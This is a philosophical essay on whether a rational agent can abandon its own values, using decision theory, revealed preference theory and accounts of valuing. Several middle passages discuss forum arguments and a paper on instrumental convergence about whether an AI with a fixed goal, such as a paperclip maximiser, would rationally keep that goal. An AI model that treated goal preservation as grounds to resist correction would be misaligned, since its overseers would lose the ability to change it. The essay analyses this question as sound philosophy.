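# Can a Rational Agent Give Up Its Values?

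## The puzzle and the ideas it uses

Philosophers of action and decision theorists ask whether a rational agent can give up its values. Decision theory is the formal study of choice. An agent is anything that makes choices, usually a person but in some of the literature a machine. A value is something an agent cares about in a way that guides its choices.

Suppose that a woman called Ingrid has campaigned since she was twenty to keep a river free of dams. At sixty she decides to stop caring about it. Doing less for the river would not satisfy her, because she wants the concern itself to fade. So she leaves the committee, cancels the newsletters, moves to a distant town and takes up other things, expecting that in a year or two the news of a dam will leave her cold. People do this sort of thing, and nothing about it looks impossible. Yet a short argument appears to show that a rational Ingrid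 could not succeed:

1. Every choice that a rational agent makes expresses its values.
2. If a rational agent abandons its values, abandoning them is one of its choices.
3. So the choice to abandon its values expresses the very values that the agent meant to abandon.
4. So the agent has not really abandoned anything.

Premise 1 is attractive because a choice that expressed nothing Ingrid cares about would look more like a twitch than a decision. Abandoning a value means knowingly causing oneself to stop holding it, so Premise 2 does not cover values that fade through age or illness.

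The inferences are weaker than the premises. Lines 1 and 2 imply only that Ingrid's decision expresses some value of hers, which might be her wish for a quiet old age rather than her concern for the river. Line 3 follows only if she is giving up everything she values, or if the river is all she cares about. The step to line 4 also has a gap, because a choice might express a value when it is made and still leave the chooser without that value later, just as someone who resigns holds the post when writing the letter but not afterwards.

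### Two conclusions

Some people conclude from the argument that abandoning one's values is impossible, while others conclude that it is possible but irrational. Nobody can hold both views about the same act, because a rule against doing something has no purpose if no one can do it.

The two views also need different support. Someone who claims that abandonment is impossible needs an account of values and choices on which Ingrid's decision cannot be what it seems to be, but doesn't need a rule of rationality. Someone who claims that abandonment is irrational must grant that she can do it and identify a rule that she breaks, and the numbered argument contains no such rule.

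It is easy to move from one view to the other because "no rational agent can abandon its values" implies that anyone who does abandon them is not rational, which sounds like a criticism. But according to the argument, Ingrid's failing would be that her choice expressed none of her values, as if she had left the committee while sleepwalking. Her withdrawal is planned and deliberate, so if something is wrong with it, the problem is probably not that it expresses none of her values.

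Both views appear on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In the thread *Is it rational to modify one's utility function*, someone asked whether rationality forbids all changes to one's utility function, which represents an agent's preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes. One respondent replied, "if you want to change it, it's not your actual utility function". They reasoned that a utility function is meant to describe what the agent wants, so if the agent wants to change it, the description was wrong from the start. The respondent considered adding a second function for what the agent wants to want, but gave up on the idea because one could then ask whether the agent would ever want to change that function, and so on without end.

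The questioner then asked whether a program with a line of code directing it to maximise the number of paperclips might edit that line. The respondent answered that the utility function is whatever the agent is really after, not the line of code, and that it "defines what 'want' means".

This reply is a definition, so no counterexample can refute it. It implies that the river was never what Ingrid most deeply wanted. That may be true of some campaigners, but no fact about her forty years of work could count against it, so it is hard to see what it tells us about her. The reply also doesn't affect her project. In two years she will hear about a dam and feel nothing, and we will still need a word for that change.

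In another discussion on the forum, a participant argued that an ideally rational agent should never change its final values (the ones it holds for their own sake) if they are consistent, because making the change would mean acting on some other value. This is an odd reason for a rule, since it concerns what it is to act on a value. If it is correct, an agent with only those values could not make the change and so does not need a rule against it. Others objected that an agent might change its values as part of a bargain with a powerful counterpart. The participant eventually conceded that a perfectly rational agent can do this, using its present values to compare the agents it might become.

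Another respondent in the thread about utility functions gave a better-supported argument that changing one's utility function is at least usually irrational, reporting it as the forum's received wisdom. If an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips drops that goal, there will be fewer paperclips, so if it judges its options by paperclips it will keep the goal. This argument rests on a recognisable rule, that one should take suitable means to one's ends, and on the assumption that the AI could drop its goal. The respondent conceded that the argument is not mathematically rigorous and allows exceptions. The questioner had already pointed to what may be a large class of exceptions, since we regularly think that unhappy people should change their goals.

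Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that any such rule is broken. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has. In an online debate over the paper, one of the three explained that they do not predict that AI systems will change their goals, and claim only that a system that did so would not be irrational about means. A critic answered that the agent goes wrong when it decides to drop the goal, while it still has it. Both sides accept that an agent can drop a goal, and they disagree only about whether doing so breaks the rule.

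### Beliefs, preferences and two kinds of value

A belief is an agent's view of how things are. Beliefs come in degrees, which decision theorists write as probabilities. A preference ranks one option or outcome above another. Ingrid's preference for attending a hearing over staying at home depends on both what she values and what she believes hearings achieve.

Philosophers separate what someone values for its own sake from what she values as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) brings out the difference with a run of questions. Why is it good to help people in need? Because it is good that their needs be satisfied. Why is that good? Perhaps because it pleases them. What is good about that? Sooner or later the only answer left is that it just is. Ingrid can go through the same exercise. She attends hearings to stop the dam, and she wants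 to stop the dam so that the river runs free. If she has nothing further to say, the free river is a final value for her, and the hearings have instrumental value. (The encyclopedia's questions are about what is good. The puzzle is about what an agent values, and people can value worthless things for their own sake.)

Final value is also distinct from intrinsic value in one strict sense of the term. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) says that a thing has intrinsic value insofar as its value depends on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Traditional moral philosophy treated these as the same, and Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, is among those who distinguish them. Ingrid may care about the river for its own sake partly because she grew up beside it, which is not an internal property of the river. Her value is still final, which is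 enough for the puzzle.

Instrumental values change with beliefs. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* ("terminal" is the forum's word for "final") describes a man who wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would want to keep it away from her, but his concern for her life would be unchanged. It is therefore easy to explain why someone would give up an instrumental value. Ingrid drops petitions once she learns that officials ignore them, because she valued petitions for the sake of the river.

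That explanation isn't available for a final value, but defenders of the impossibility view tend to bring it back by replying that any final value someone appears to give up was instrumental all along. For example, the participant who argued against changing final values said that an agent that cares less about paperclips after learning that they are dangerous must have cared about safety. The reply is plausible in that case, but giving it in every case assumes the view it is supposed to prove.

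### Expected utility

The standard account of how beliefs and values combine in a choice is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The expected utility of an action A is

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O. P(O | A) is the probability of O if the agent does A, and U(O) is the utility of O. According to the theory, a rational agent chooses an action with the highest total.

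In *Decision Theory*, Thoma works through a choice between a year on a boat in the Caribbean and a year at home. The chooser thinks there is a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy. The year on the boat has a utility of 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is storm-damaged, while the year at home has a utility of 100 either way.

- Boat: 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110
- Home: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

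So she should go. If her confidence in the boat drops to 40% and her utilities stay the same, the expected utility of going is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 20 = 92, and she should stay, although her values haven't changed. If instead her confidence stays at 50% but she comes to enjoy sailing less, so that a year on a sound boat is worth only 150, the expected utility of going is 85, and again she should stay. An onlooker who sees only that she doesn't go sailing can't tell whether her beliefs or her values changed. Ingrid's absence from the committee is ambiguous in the same way. She may have stopped caring about the river, or she may care as much as ever and have concluded that the dam will be built whatever she does.

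The formula also helps with premise 1, because it assigns utility to outcomes and expected utility to actions, and talk of choices "expressing values" tends to blur the two. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who holds that people care only about their own states of mind. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have acted for the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. Yudkowsky objects that this treats the action's high expected utility as if it were one of the outcomes she wanted. She wanted her son to live. Similarly, if Ingrid is rational and chooses to withdraw, then withdrawing had the highest expected utility among her options, but it does not follow that being rid of the value was itself something she valued.

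The formula takes the utility function as given, and as Thoma notes, the theory makes no prescriptions about the specific content of an agent's ends. When one of the available actions is to change the utility function, the formula doesn't specify whether U should be the agent's present function or the one the agent would have afterwards. The question that began the thread on utility functions was essentially about this choice. A dam would be a disaster by Ingrid's present values but would hardly matter by the values she hopes to have, so the two calculations may well give opposite answers.

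### The words that carry the argument

The argument depends on what "express", "value", "give up" and "rational" mean. Saying that a choice expresses a value may mean that the choice fits the value, was caused by it, or commits the chooser to it. "Value" may mean whatever Ingrid's choices reveal, as in the blunt forum reply, or something she could hold and fail to act on. "Give up" may mean acting against a value, revising it for reasons, or ceasing to hold it.

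In explaining "rational", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) separates the question of what would make an agent's attitudes and actions cohere from the question of what the agent has reason to do. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin is coherent when she mixes the petrol with tonic, though on at least one view she has no reason to drink it. A madman who wants a nuclear war above all else is coherent when he presses the button to start one, but many would deny that he ought to press it.

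Southan, Ward and Semler make a related distinction between means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, and ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends based on reasons. If Ingrid were ends-rational, she could give up the river because she had come to think it was not worth forty years. That would be an ordinary reason, and it could be a good or bad one.

Coherence alone allows an agent to give up an end. Suppose Ingrid intends to save the river, believes she can do so only if she forms an intention to sue, and will not form one. These attitudes clash. On what philosophers call the wide-scope reading of the coherence requirement, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways out: she can form the intention to sue, stop believing that she needs to, or drop the end. Critics object that these are not equally rational,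 and giving up the belief merely because it is inconvenient looks worse than the other two. But dropping the end removes the clash, so anyone who calls Ingrid irrational for letting the river go needs a further rule, perhaps about which ends are worth keeping, or about what a person's aims on one day require of her on the next.

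## What it means for a choice to express a value

According to premise 1, every choice that a rational agent makes expresses its values. "Expresses" could stand for any of these relations:

- A choice fits a value if the value favours that choice, given what the agent believes.
- A value causes a choice if the agent's holding it is part of what produced the choice.
- A choice commits the chooser to a value if, by making it, she takes the position that the thing is worth choosing.

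A choice can fit a value without being caused by it or expressing it. Suppose the river committee has become quarrelsome in the month Ingrid leaves. Leaving fits a dislike of quarrels, which she may well have. But the dislike may have played no part in her decision, and by leaving she takes no position on whether quarrels are bad.

### Fit

Economists have worked out the idea of fit in detail. In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to rid economics of utility, which most of his colleagues thought nobody could measure, and to derive the laws of consumer demand from observable choices alone. His approach became known as revealed preference theory. Under its best-known condition, the weak axiom, a shopper who takes one basket of goods when she could have afforded a second never takes the second when she could have afforded the first. Samuelson could not derive all of standard demand theory this way. Beck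 (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes how Houthakker derived the rest in 1950 by adding further conditions, and how Afriat found a way in 1967 to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices. Economists now estimate such functions from observed choices and use them to predict choices in new situations.

Earlier theories derived choice from preference. Revealed preference theory reverses the order, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, and treats a preference ordering as a formal summary of what someone chooses. If an agent's values are only a summary of its choices, premise 1 is close to a truism. The economist Alan Sweezy complained early on that "each individual acts as he desires" reduces to "each individual acts as he acts", an objection Rothbard reports and rejects in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare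 Economics*.

The truism is easy to confuse with a more interesting claim. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) describes a man who joins a riot against the government. He reveals that he would rather riot than not, but it doesn't follow that he wants a change of government. He may have joined only because he thought it was dangerous to stay out. Similarly, Ingrid reveals that she would rather leave the committee than stay, but we can't yet infer anything from this about her attitude to the river.

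The weak axiom forbids a shopper to reverse her choice between the same two baskets, but only on the assumption that her preferences stay the same. An economist who sees a reversal can conclude that the shopper is inconsistent or that her preferences have changed, but he cannot determine which from the axiom alone.

### What a representation theorem proves

Much of the appeal of inferring an agent's values from its choices comes from mathematical results called representation theorems. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) give the typical form in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. If an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, there is a probability function p and a utility function u such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher expected utility under p and u. One constraint is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to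 C to prefer A to C as well. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

The theorem therefore shows that for any orderly set of preferences, there is a set of numbers that would generate them. Meacham and Weisberg deny that it shows these numbers are the agent's actual beliefs and desires. They point out that representing a cash machine as a tireless human teller doesn't make it one.

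Their other example is closer to the puzzle about values. Suppose that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and that a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, understood as dispositions to behave, unchanged. He now badly wants Irene Adler to be in danger, but he keeps acting to keep her safe. Because the representation theorem takes only preferences as input, it assigns him the same utilities as before, even though he has lost his values.

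One might reply that such a Holmes is impossible, because desires that never showed up in behaviour would not be desires. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this assumes a connection between desire and preference that the theorem doesn't establish. The assumption may be right, but anyone who uses a representation theorem to defend premise 1 has to argue for it separately.

### Sen, Hausman and Thoma

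Sen (1973) argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* that revealed preference theory depends on the idea it was supposed to replace. Consistency conditions like the weak axiom look reasonable because we assume that a person's choices reveal an underlying preference. Without that assumption, we would have little reason to expect someone who took one basket on Monday to take it again on Tuesday.

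Sen also used the prisoner's dilemma to show that choices can fit a preference the chooser doesn't have. Two prisoners each want the shortest possible sentence and care nothing for each other. Each would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other did, but both would serve longer if both confessed than if both stayed silent. Suppose that they both follow a rule against informing and stay silent. An observer who read their preferences off their choices would say that each cares about the other, which is false. (The next section takes up Sen's later work on acting from commitment.)

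Some of the theory's modern defenders reply that it does not deny that people have motives (described in Hédoin 2016, *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*). This may be a good defence of the theory as a tool for economists, who often don't need to know why people buy what they buy. But it doesn't help premise 1, because whether Ingrid has given up the river depends on the motives that the theory leaves out.

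Another objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, as the boat example showed. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, holds that a preference is a ranking that reflects everything the agent considers relevant. He borrows an example from Francesco Guala. Vincent eats at Pizza Bella Napoli because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Pizza Vesuvio better but also eats at Bella Napoli, because he wrongly believes that Vesuvio is closed.

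Hausman adds that we have preferences about things we never get to choose. A voter chooses how to mark her ballot, but we can't explain her choice without mentioning who she wants to win, which isn't up to her. Similarly, Ingrid has chosen whether to go to a hearing and whether to write to a minister, but she has never had the choice between a dam and no dam. If preferences were only patterns in choices, it would be hard to say that she had one about the dam. A defender of that view can appeal to what she would choose if the decision were hers. Hausman replies that being disposed to choose something if one believed it was available is already a mental state, and a preference in his sense.

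*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) concedes part of the objection about belief. The theorist has to describe the options as the agent sees them, so Pizza Vesuvio does not count as one of Tony's options. This brings in beliefs, but Thoma argues that the theorist can still treat preferences as patterns in choice. Hausman finds the result awkward because we can no longer say that Tony and Vincent made the same choice, or tell by watching them what either one chose.

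As Beck reports Thoma's proposal, a description of an option should include any feature that would affect the agent's choice if she believed it was present. These are presumably the features she cares about, so Beck concludes that the theorist is using information about the agent's motives without calling it that. I think this matters more for our puzzle than for economics, where a rough description of the options is often good enough. To say that Ingrid's choices fit some value, we must first say what she was choosing between, and we can't do that properly without a view about what she values.

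### A utility function for every policy

If there is no limit on what a description of an option may include, some utility function will fit any behaviour whatever. Let a policy be a complete rule for behaviour, one that specifies an action for every situation, where a situation includes everything that has happened so far. Take any policy and call it π. Now define a utility function over complete histories of the world:

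U(h) = 1 if every choice the agent makes in history h is the one that π prescribes

U(h) = 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π is certain to produce a history with utility 1. No history has a higher utility, so following π maximises expected utility whatever the agent believes about the rest of the world. Since π could have been any policy, every policy maximises expected utility for some utility function.

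In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Grace (2021) illustrates this with a creature that twitches on the ground. Its utility function assigns 1 to whichever twitch it actually makes in each situation and 0 to anything else, so the creature always gets exactly what it "wants". The AI researcher Rohin Shah had used this construction to argue that an AI system could maximise expected utility without being directed at a goal in any ordinary sense. Grace accepts the argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goal-directed behaviour.

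Suppose a man called Bernard drinks tea on Monday and Tuesday mornings, renounces tea on Tuesday night, and drinks coffee on Wednesday and Thursday mornings. Both drinks are in the cupboard all week. On one description, his utility is the number of mornings on which he drinks tea before renouncing it or coffee afterwards, so he scores four out of four. This function is the same all week, so on this description he has not given up a value.

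In another description, Bernard has a utility function on Monday and Tuesday that gives 1 to a cup of tea that morning and 0 to a cup of coffee. From Wednesday he has a different function, which gives 1 to coffee and 0 to tea. He again does the best he can every morning, but on this description he stopped valuing tea on Tuesday night.

His choices fit both descriptions equally well. The renunciation doesn't separate them either. On the first description it costs him nothing, because he could have scored four by drinking tea all week. On the second, his early function concerns only that morning's cup, so it is indifferent to what he drinks on Wednesday. (If it had counted all his future cups of tea, a Bernard who foresaw the effect of renouncing would have had a reason not to do it. We could then make the choices fit again by adding some utility for the renunciation itself.)

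So if "expresses" means "fits some utility function", premise 1 is true of Bernard, but it would be true whatever he drank. It can't support the conclusion that he has kept his old values, because his choices also fit a description in which he has lost one of them.

The problem also arises with ordinary choices. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each time. Her flatmate wants to describe both choices with one consistent preference. She isn't indifferent, since on each day she would have looked for the drink she chose if he had mislaid it. He could say that her preference changed overnight, or that she acted against it on one of the days. Or he could describe the options in more detail. She had an important meeting on the second day and thought tea would be easier on her nerves,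 so he could treat the options as "coffee before an important meeting", "tea on a quiet day" and so on. A single ranking of these options fits both mornings.

The last description is plainly the best one, but the flatmate knows this because he knows about the meeting and about Thoma. He could not have learned it just from two mornings of drinking. Piper describes the same difficulty more generally in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Suppose someone has ranked all his ends and then pursues another end that conflicts with them. We might accuse him of violating his own ranking, but a revealed preference theorist would treat his action as conclusive evidence that he has changed the ranking and that the new end now ranks where his behaviour puts it. A theorist who always answers this way can never find anyone acting against their values. By the same method, the theorist can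 always find a single ordering under which nobody's values change.

### Simplicity

One reply is that some of these utility functions are absurd and that we should prefer the simplest one that fits. This deals with the example of the twitching creature. To write down its utility function, we would have to list what it does in every situation, so the function would be no shorter than the behaviour it is supposed to summarise and would not help us predict the next twitch.

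One fixed function can also explain choices more simply than a series of changes. If Thoma drinks tea before every important meeting for a year and coffee on other days, the flatmate can account for the whole year with one ranking. Otherwise he would have to suppose that her preferences flip dozens of times, always on the morning of a meeting. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) defends revealed preference theory on related grounds. She argues that its critics assume the wrong view of explanation, and she recommends a unificationist view, on which we can explain a choice by showing how it fits a wider pattern.

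Bernard's case is harder, because he switches once. The fixed function has to include the renunciation, and the pair of functions has to specify when the second replaces the first, so neither is clearly simpler. More evidence might help. If Bernard also sold his teapot, stopped reading his tea merchant's catalogue and stopped talking about Assam, a single loss of interest would explain all of it, whereas the fixed function would need a clause about the renunciation for each new behaviour. I think we would come to believe that Ingrid had stopped caring about the river in roughly the same way, from many small changes that are hard to explain otherwise.

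Still, simplicity helps us judge which description to believe, without making that description true. If one account of Bernard is right and the other wrong, it must be because of some fact about Bernard.

### Cause

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee always comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, the choices fit a preference for red cups just as well, so he asks why we shouldn't say that the choice depends on the colour. We would say that it depends on the taste because the taste motivates the drinker. We could check this by swapping the cups.

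This causal sense of "express" requires a value to be something real in the agent, which revealed preference theorists decline to assume. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the assumption. They compare preferences and beliefs to electrons, which physicists can't observe directly but take to exist because their best theories refer to them. Beck explains why a mere pattern in choices can't cause those choices. If preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, then "I chose it because I preferred it" means "I chose it because I chose it", which can't be a causal explanation because no event causes itself.

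If a choice expresses the value that caused it, we can test two explanations of why Bernard stopped drinking tea. He may have wanted steady nerves all along, and drunk tea because it seemed to calm him, until he came to believe on Tuesday that it made him jumpy. Or he may have lost his taste for it. Tea without caffeine should tempt him in the first case but not in the second. A critic could still write down a utility function that fits whatever he does next, because the construction covers every possible situation, but unlike the two explanations, that function is not a hypothesis about what goes on in Bernard.

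Beck makes a similar point about Thoma's example. If we see her only on quiet days, when she always drinks coffee, a function that always ranks coffee above tea adequately summarizes everything we have seen. But it is wrong as a claim about the mechanism that produces her choices, because a looming meeting would change what she does.

Thoma herself doubts that the detailed rankings of decision theory correspond to anything in people's heads. When she drinks coffee on a quiet morning, she need not have any attitude to "coffee on a day with no meeting when there is enough left for my flatmate". She likes the taste of coffee, and on other days she wants to keep calm. Ordinary explanations cite these broader attitudes, and she thinks decision theory is at best an indirect way of finding them. Beck replies that a detailed utility function can still be informative about causes if it accounts for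 many choices, because it rules out mechanisms that could not have produced them all.

The disagreement affects how we should describe Ingrid. Her concern for the river resembles Thoma's liking for coffee. It is one of many broad attitudes that combine to produce her choices. A utility function ranks whole outcomes and reflects all her concerns together. If her concern for the river fades, many of her rankings will change, but rankings can also change without any concern fading, for instance when she gains a new one. "Her utility function changed" and "she gave up a value" are therefore different claims, though the forum discussions in the previous section tend to treat them as the same.

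In the causal sense, premise 1 is plausible for decisions like Ingrid's, which she planned over months and could explain. It is less clear whether it holds for every choice. That depends on how we treat habits, impulses and cases in which people do what they think they shouldn't.

Suppose it does hold. The value that produced Ingrid's decision might be her wish for a quiet old age, but it might even be her concern for the river, if she has watched it decline for forty years and can't bear to watch any longer. In that case, the value she meant to abandon did lead her to decide to abandon it, so line 3 is true. Line 4 still doesn't follow, since her concern for the river may be gone in two years because it drove her to move away.

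The argument is tempting partly because it draws on both fit and cause. Premise 1 is safe if expressing a value only means fitting it, since some value will always fit. The conclusion is interesting when the value is a cause of the choice, because it then concerns something real in Ingrid that is supposed to have persisted through her decision. But we may have made up the value that is guaranteed to fit her choice, and the values that caused it are not guaranteed to last.

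### Commitment

On the third reading, a choice expresses a value because the chooser takes a position in making it. Jean-Paul Sartre defended a strong version of this in his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*. He claimed that to choose something is to affirm its worth, because we can never choose what is worse. He thought we affirm its worth for everyone, so a man who marries and has children commits himself to monogamy as a way for people in general to live, whether or not he has thought about them.

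Sartre's main example is a student who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to leave for England and join the Free French. But his mother lived only for him, and his departure might destroy her. Sartre thought no moral doctrine could settle the matter. The student was inclined to trust his feelings and stay if he loved his mother enough. But according to Sartre, he could say that he loved her enough to stay only once he had stayed. The feeling therefore could not justify the choice, because the choice determined how strong the feeling was.

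On this view, the choice settles what the student values, whereas on the causal picture an existing value produces the choice. This view also seems to leave no way of avoiding premise 1, because Sartre held that refusing to choose is a choice too. Ingrid might never decide anything about the river and just leave the newsletters unopened and let her membership lapse. If she knows the question is there and leaves it undecided, Sartre would say that she has still answered it.

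Both claims are open to doubt. People seem to choose what they judge to be worse, as when a man who has resolved to go to bed starts another film. A more cautious version of the first claim is that anyone who deliberately chooses something is committed to the view that it has some merit. A refusal may count as a choice, but it is often hard to say what it affirms. Someone might leave the newsletters unopened out of boredom or guilt, because they believe the campaign is lost, or because they plan to read them all in the spring.

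But suppose that Sartre is right. Ingrid's decision then affirms what she chose, which is a life in which the river no longer matters to her. It doesn't affirm the river. Line 3 said that the decision expresses the very values she meant to abandon, and on this reading it expresses something close to the opposite. (Some philosophers, known as constitutivists, think that certain commitments come with being an agent at all, so that no choice could cancel them. A concern for one river is not a likely candidate.)

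Sartre's view doesn't suggest that commitments are hard to give up, either. In *Being and Nothingness* he describes a gambler who has sincerely resolved never to play again. Near the gaming table, the man finds that yesterday's resolution has no power over him and that he must make it again if he wants to keep it. If values work this way, Ingrid's forty years of campaigning don't by themselves keep her committed to the river. She would have had to renew that commitment each time, and she doesn't renew it at sixty.

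Commitment also differs from caring. Someone who votes for a motion is committed to supporting it, and colleagues can fairly complain if she doesn't, but she may never have cared about it and may soon forget it. So a proof that Ingrid's decision committed her to something wouldn't show what she cares about now, let alone what she will care about in two years.

### The comparison with psychological egoism

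The argument about Ingrid resembles an old argument for psychological egoism, the view that people always act ultimately for their own benefit. The egoist observes that whenever I act voluntarily, I act on some desire of mine, and that if I get what I want, I am satisfied. The egoist concludes that I was really after my own satisfaction, even if I was nursing a sick friend.

In his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726, the English clergyman Joseph Butler argued that acting on one's own desires is not always self-love. He agreed that every desire that moves a person is their own, and so is the pleasure of satisfying it. But if that were enough to make a desire a form of self-love, every possible action would come from self-love, and the word would no longer distinguish one motive from another. Butler added that the pleasure usually depends on a desire for something other than pleasure. A meal pleases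 a hungry man because he wanted food, and nursing a friend could hardly satisfy someone who didn't care whether the friend recovered.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg restated the answer in his essay *Psychological Egoism*. He argued that a motive is selfish because of what it aims at, not because it belongs to the person who acts on it. He retold a story about Abraham Lincoln, who had been telling a fellow passenger in a coach that all good deeds are selfish. As they crossed a bridge, they saw a sow in distress because her piglets were about to drown. Lincoln had the driver stop, went back and pulled them out. His companion asked where the selfishness came in, and Lincoln said that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there. Feinberg replied that a man who didn't care about the piglets would have lost no peace of mind over them.

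Readers can easily make the same mistake about Premise 1. If Ingrid decides to stop caring about the river, her own values lead her to that decision. But the fact that these values are hers doesn't mean that they favour keeping the values she has. They may favour time with her grandchildren, or an end to forty years of worry. They may even include a desire to be rid of her concern for the river.

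Butler's second point also applies to Ingrid, who will probably feel relieved when the concern has gone. Her relief would be poor evidence that relief was what she valued most all along, though a defender of the impossibility view might draw that conclusion. She might have expected relief and still have acted for another reason, just as Lincoln got his peace of mind by acting for the sake of the piglets. We would need more evidence about Ingrid to know why she acted.

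Feinberg noted that egoists often present their view as a discovery about human nature and then defend it as if it were true by definition. When someone mentions a soldier who threw himself on a grenade, egoists reply that he must have wanted to, and no case would make them withdraw the claim. People defend Premise 1 in the same way when they answer every proposed counterexample by inventing a value to fit it. If we read Premise 1 as a claim about what causes people's choices, it could be false, since a single deliberate choice that none of the chooser's values helped to produce would refute it.

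## Choices that do not express the chooser's values

People sometimes do things on purpose that arguably none of their values favour. An addict who hates his addiction takes the drug anyway, a man who has decided to go to bed starts another film, and a shopper picks up one of two identical tins of soup. Whether any of these cases refutes premise 1 depends on what valuing is.

### Valuing and wanting

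Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, uses two examples to show that people can want things they don't value at all. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, and a mother feels a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. The player gives his opponent's injury no positive weight, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh. Lasting desires can be like this too. Watson describes a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no loss in leaving them unsatisfied. He contrasts this man with a celibate who thinks that he is giving something up for a more fulfilling life.

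According to Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would say, in a calm moment and without deceiving himself, define a good and defensible life. Combined with his beliefs, they lead to judgements about what to do, all things considered. But something else may move him to act. His values and his motives must still overlap a good deal, because if a supposed value never inclined him to act, we would conclude that he didn't hold it.

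On this account, Ingrid loses the value when she stops judging that the river is worth protecting, though her feelings may take longer to change. Watson describes someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong, who still recoils from it when he sees no justification for staying married. Perhaps Ingrid changed her mind about the river years ago but still aches over it. Watson notes that a person has a reason to get rid of an unwanted desire, which he can do by satisfying it or by taking cold showers. Moving to a distant town would then be Ingrid's way of getting rid of the desire without satisfying it.

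Harry Frankfurt had divided the mind differently in a 1971 paper on freedom of the will. A second-order desire is a desire to have a desire. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire should be the one that moves you to act. Someone can have the first without the second. For example, a man who is curious about addiction may want to crave heroin without wanting the craving to make him take any. Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. He was explaining what it is to be a person and to have free will, but we can adapt his idea to valuing. Ingrid then values the river as long as she wants her concern for it to move her, and she loses the value when she no longer wants that.

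Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value*, a paper first published in 1989, identifies valuing with desiring to desire. He too has an addict in mind, one who desires his euphoric daze and hates himself for desiring it. (Lewis separates what someone values from what is a value. Roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions.)

At sixty, Ingrid wants her concern for the river to fade. If valuing the river consists in wanting to want its protection, as this account holds, she may have stopped valuing it on the day she decided this, before she cancelled any newsletters. Oddly, it would then be hard for anyone to abandon a value by first wishing to be rid of it and then taking steps, because they would lose the value as soon as they formed the wish. The exception is someone with conflicting second-order desires, who wants to go on caring about the river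 but also wants to stop caring so that they can sleep at night.

Watson objects that second-order desires are only more desires, so bringing them into a conflict adds contenders without giving any of them special authority. Someone might not care which of her second-order desires wins. Frankfurt had argued that a person can end the regress of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively to a desire. Watson answers that this is arbitrary unless the commitment matters in its own right, in which case the commitment, rather than any higher-order desire, gives the desire its authority. He also thinks that Frankfurt misdescribes how people deliberate. At twenty, Ingrid presumably asked whether the river was worth saving, and only later, if ever, which of her desires she wanted to act on.

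Michael Bratman developed a fourth account in essays published around 2000. He argues that valuing something can consist in having a policy, meaning a general intention, of giving it a certain weight in deliberation. Ingrid may judge that the river, the local hospital and the village school all deserve a lifetime's work, but put the river first because that is her policy. She could give up this value simply by deciding to drop the policy, so values are easier to give up on this account than on the other three.

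The accounts can differ on whether Ingrid has given up a value, even if we know everything about her. Suppose she still judges that the river is worth saving, but she wants to stop caring because it makes her miserable, and she has resolved to leave it out of her decisions. Watson's account implies that she still values it, at least while the judgement motivates her to some degree. Lewis's implies that she doesn't, or that she is divided. On Bratman's, she stopped valuing it when she made the resolution.

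### Addicts and weak wills

Frankfurt's unwilling addict has a desire to take the drug and a desire to refrain, and he wants the second to prevail, but it doesn't. Notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's remark that such a man can meaningfully call what moves him "a force other than his own". Frankfurt compares him with a willing addict, who is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it weakened. Both men buy the drug, but only the willing addict's purchase expresses something he values.

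One defence of premise 1 is that the unwilling addict doesn't choose. But he may have borrowed money, lied to his sister and crossed the city to get the drug, and Watson treats addicts' actions as intentional even when they are not free. Another defence is that the addict values relief from the craving. Some addicts do, and then their choice expresses that value. However, Watson points out that people who pursue what they want are not normally trying to get rid of the desire. Anyone who insists that every addict must be after relief is inferring the motive from the theory, as the psychological egoist does.

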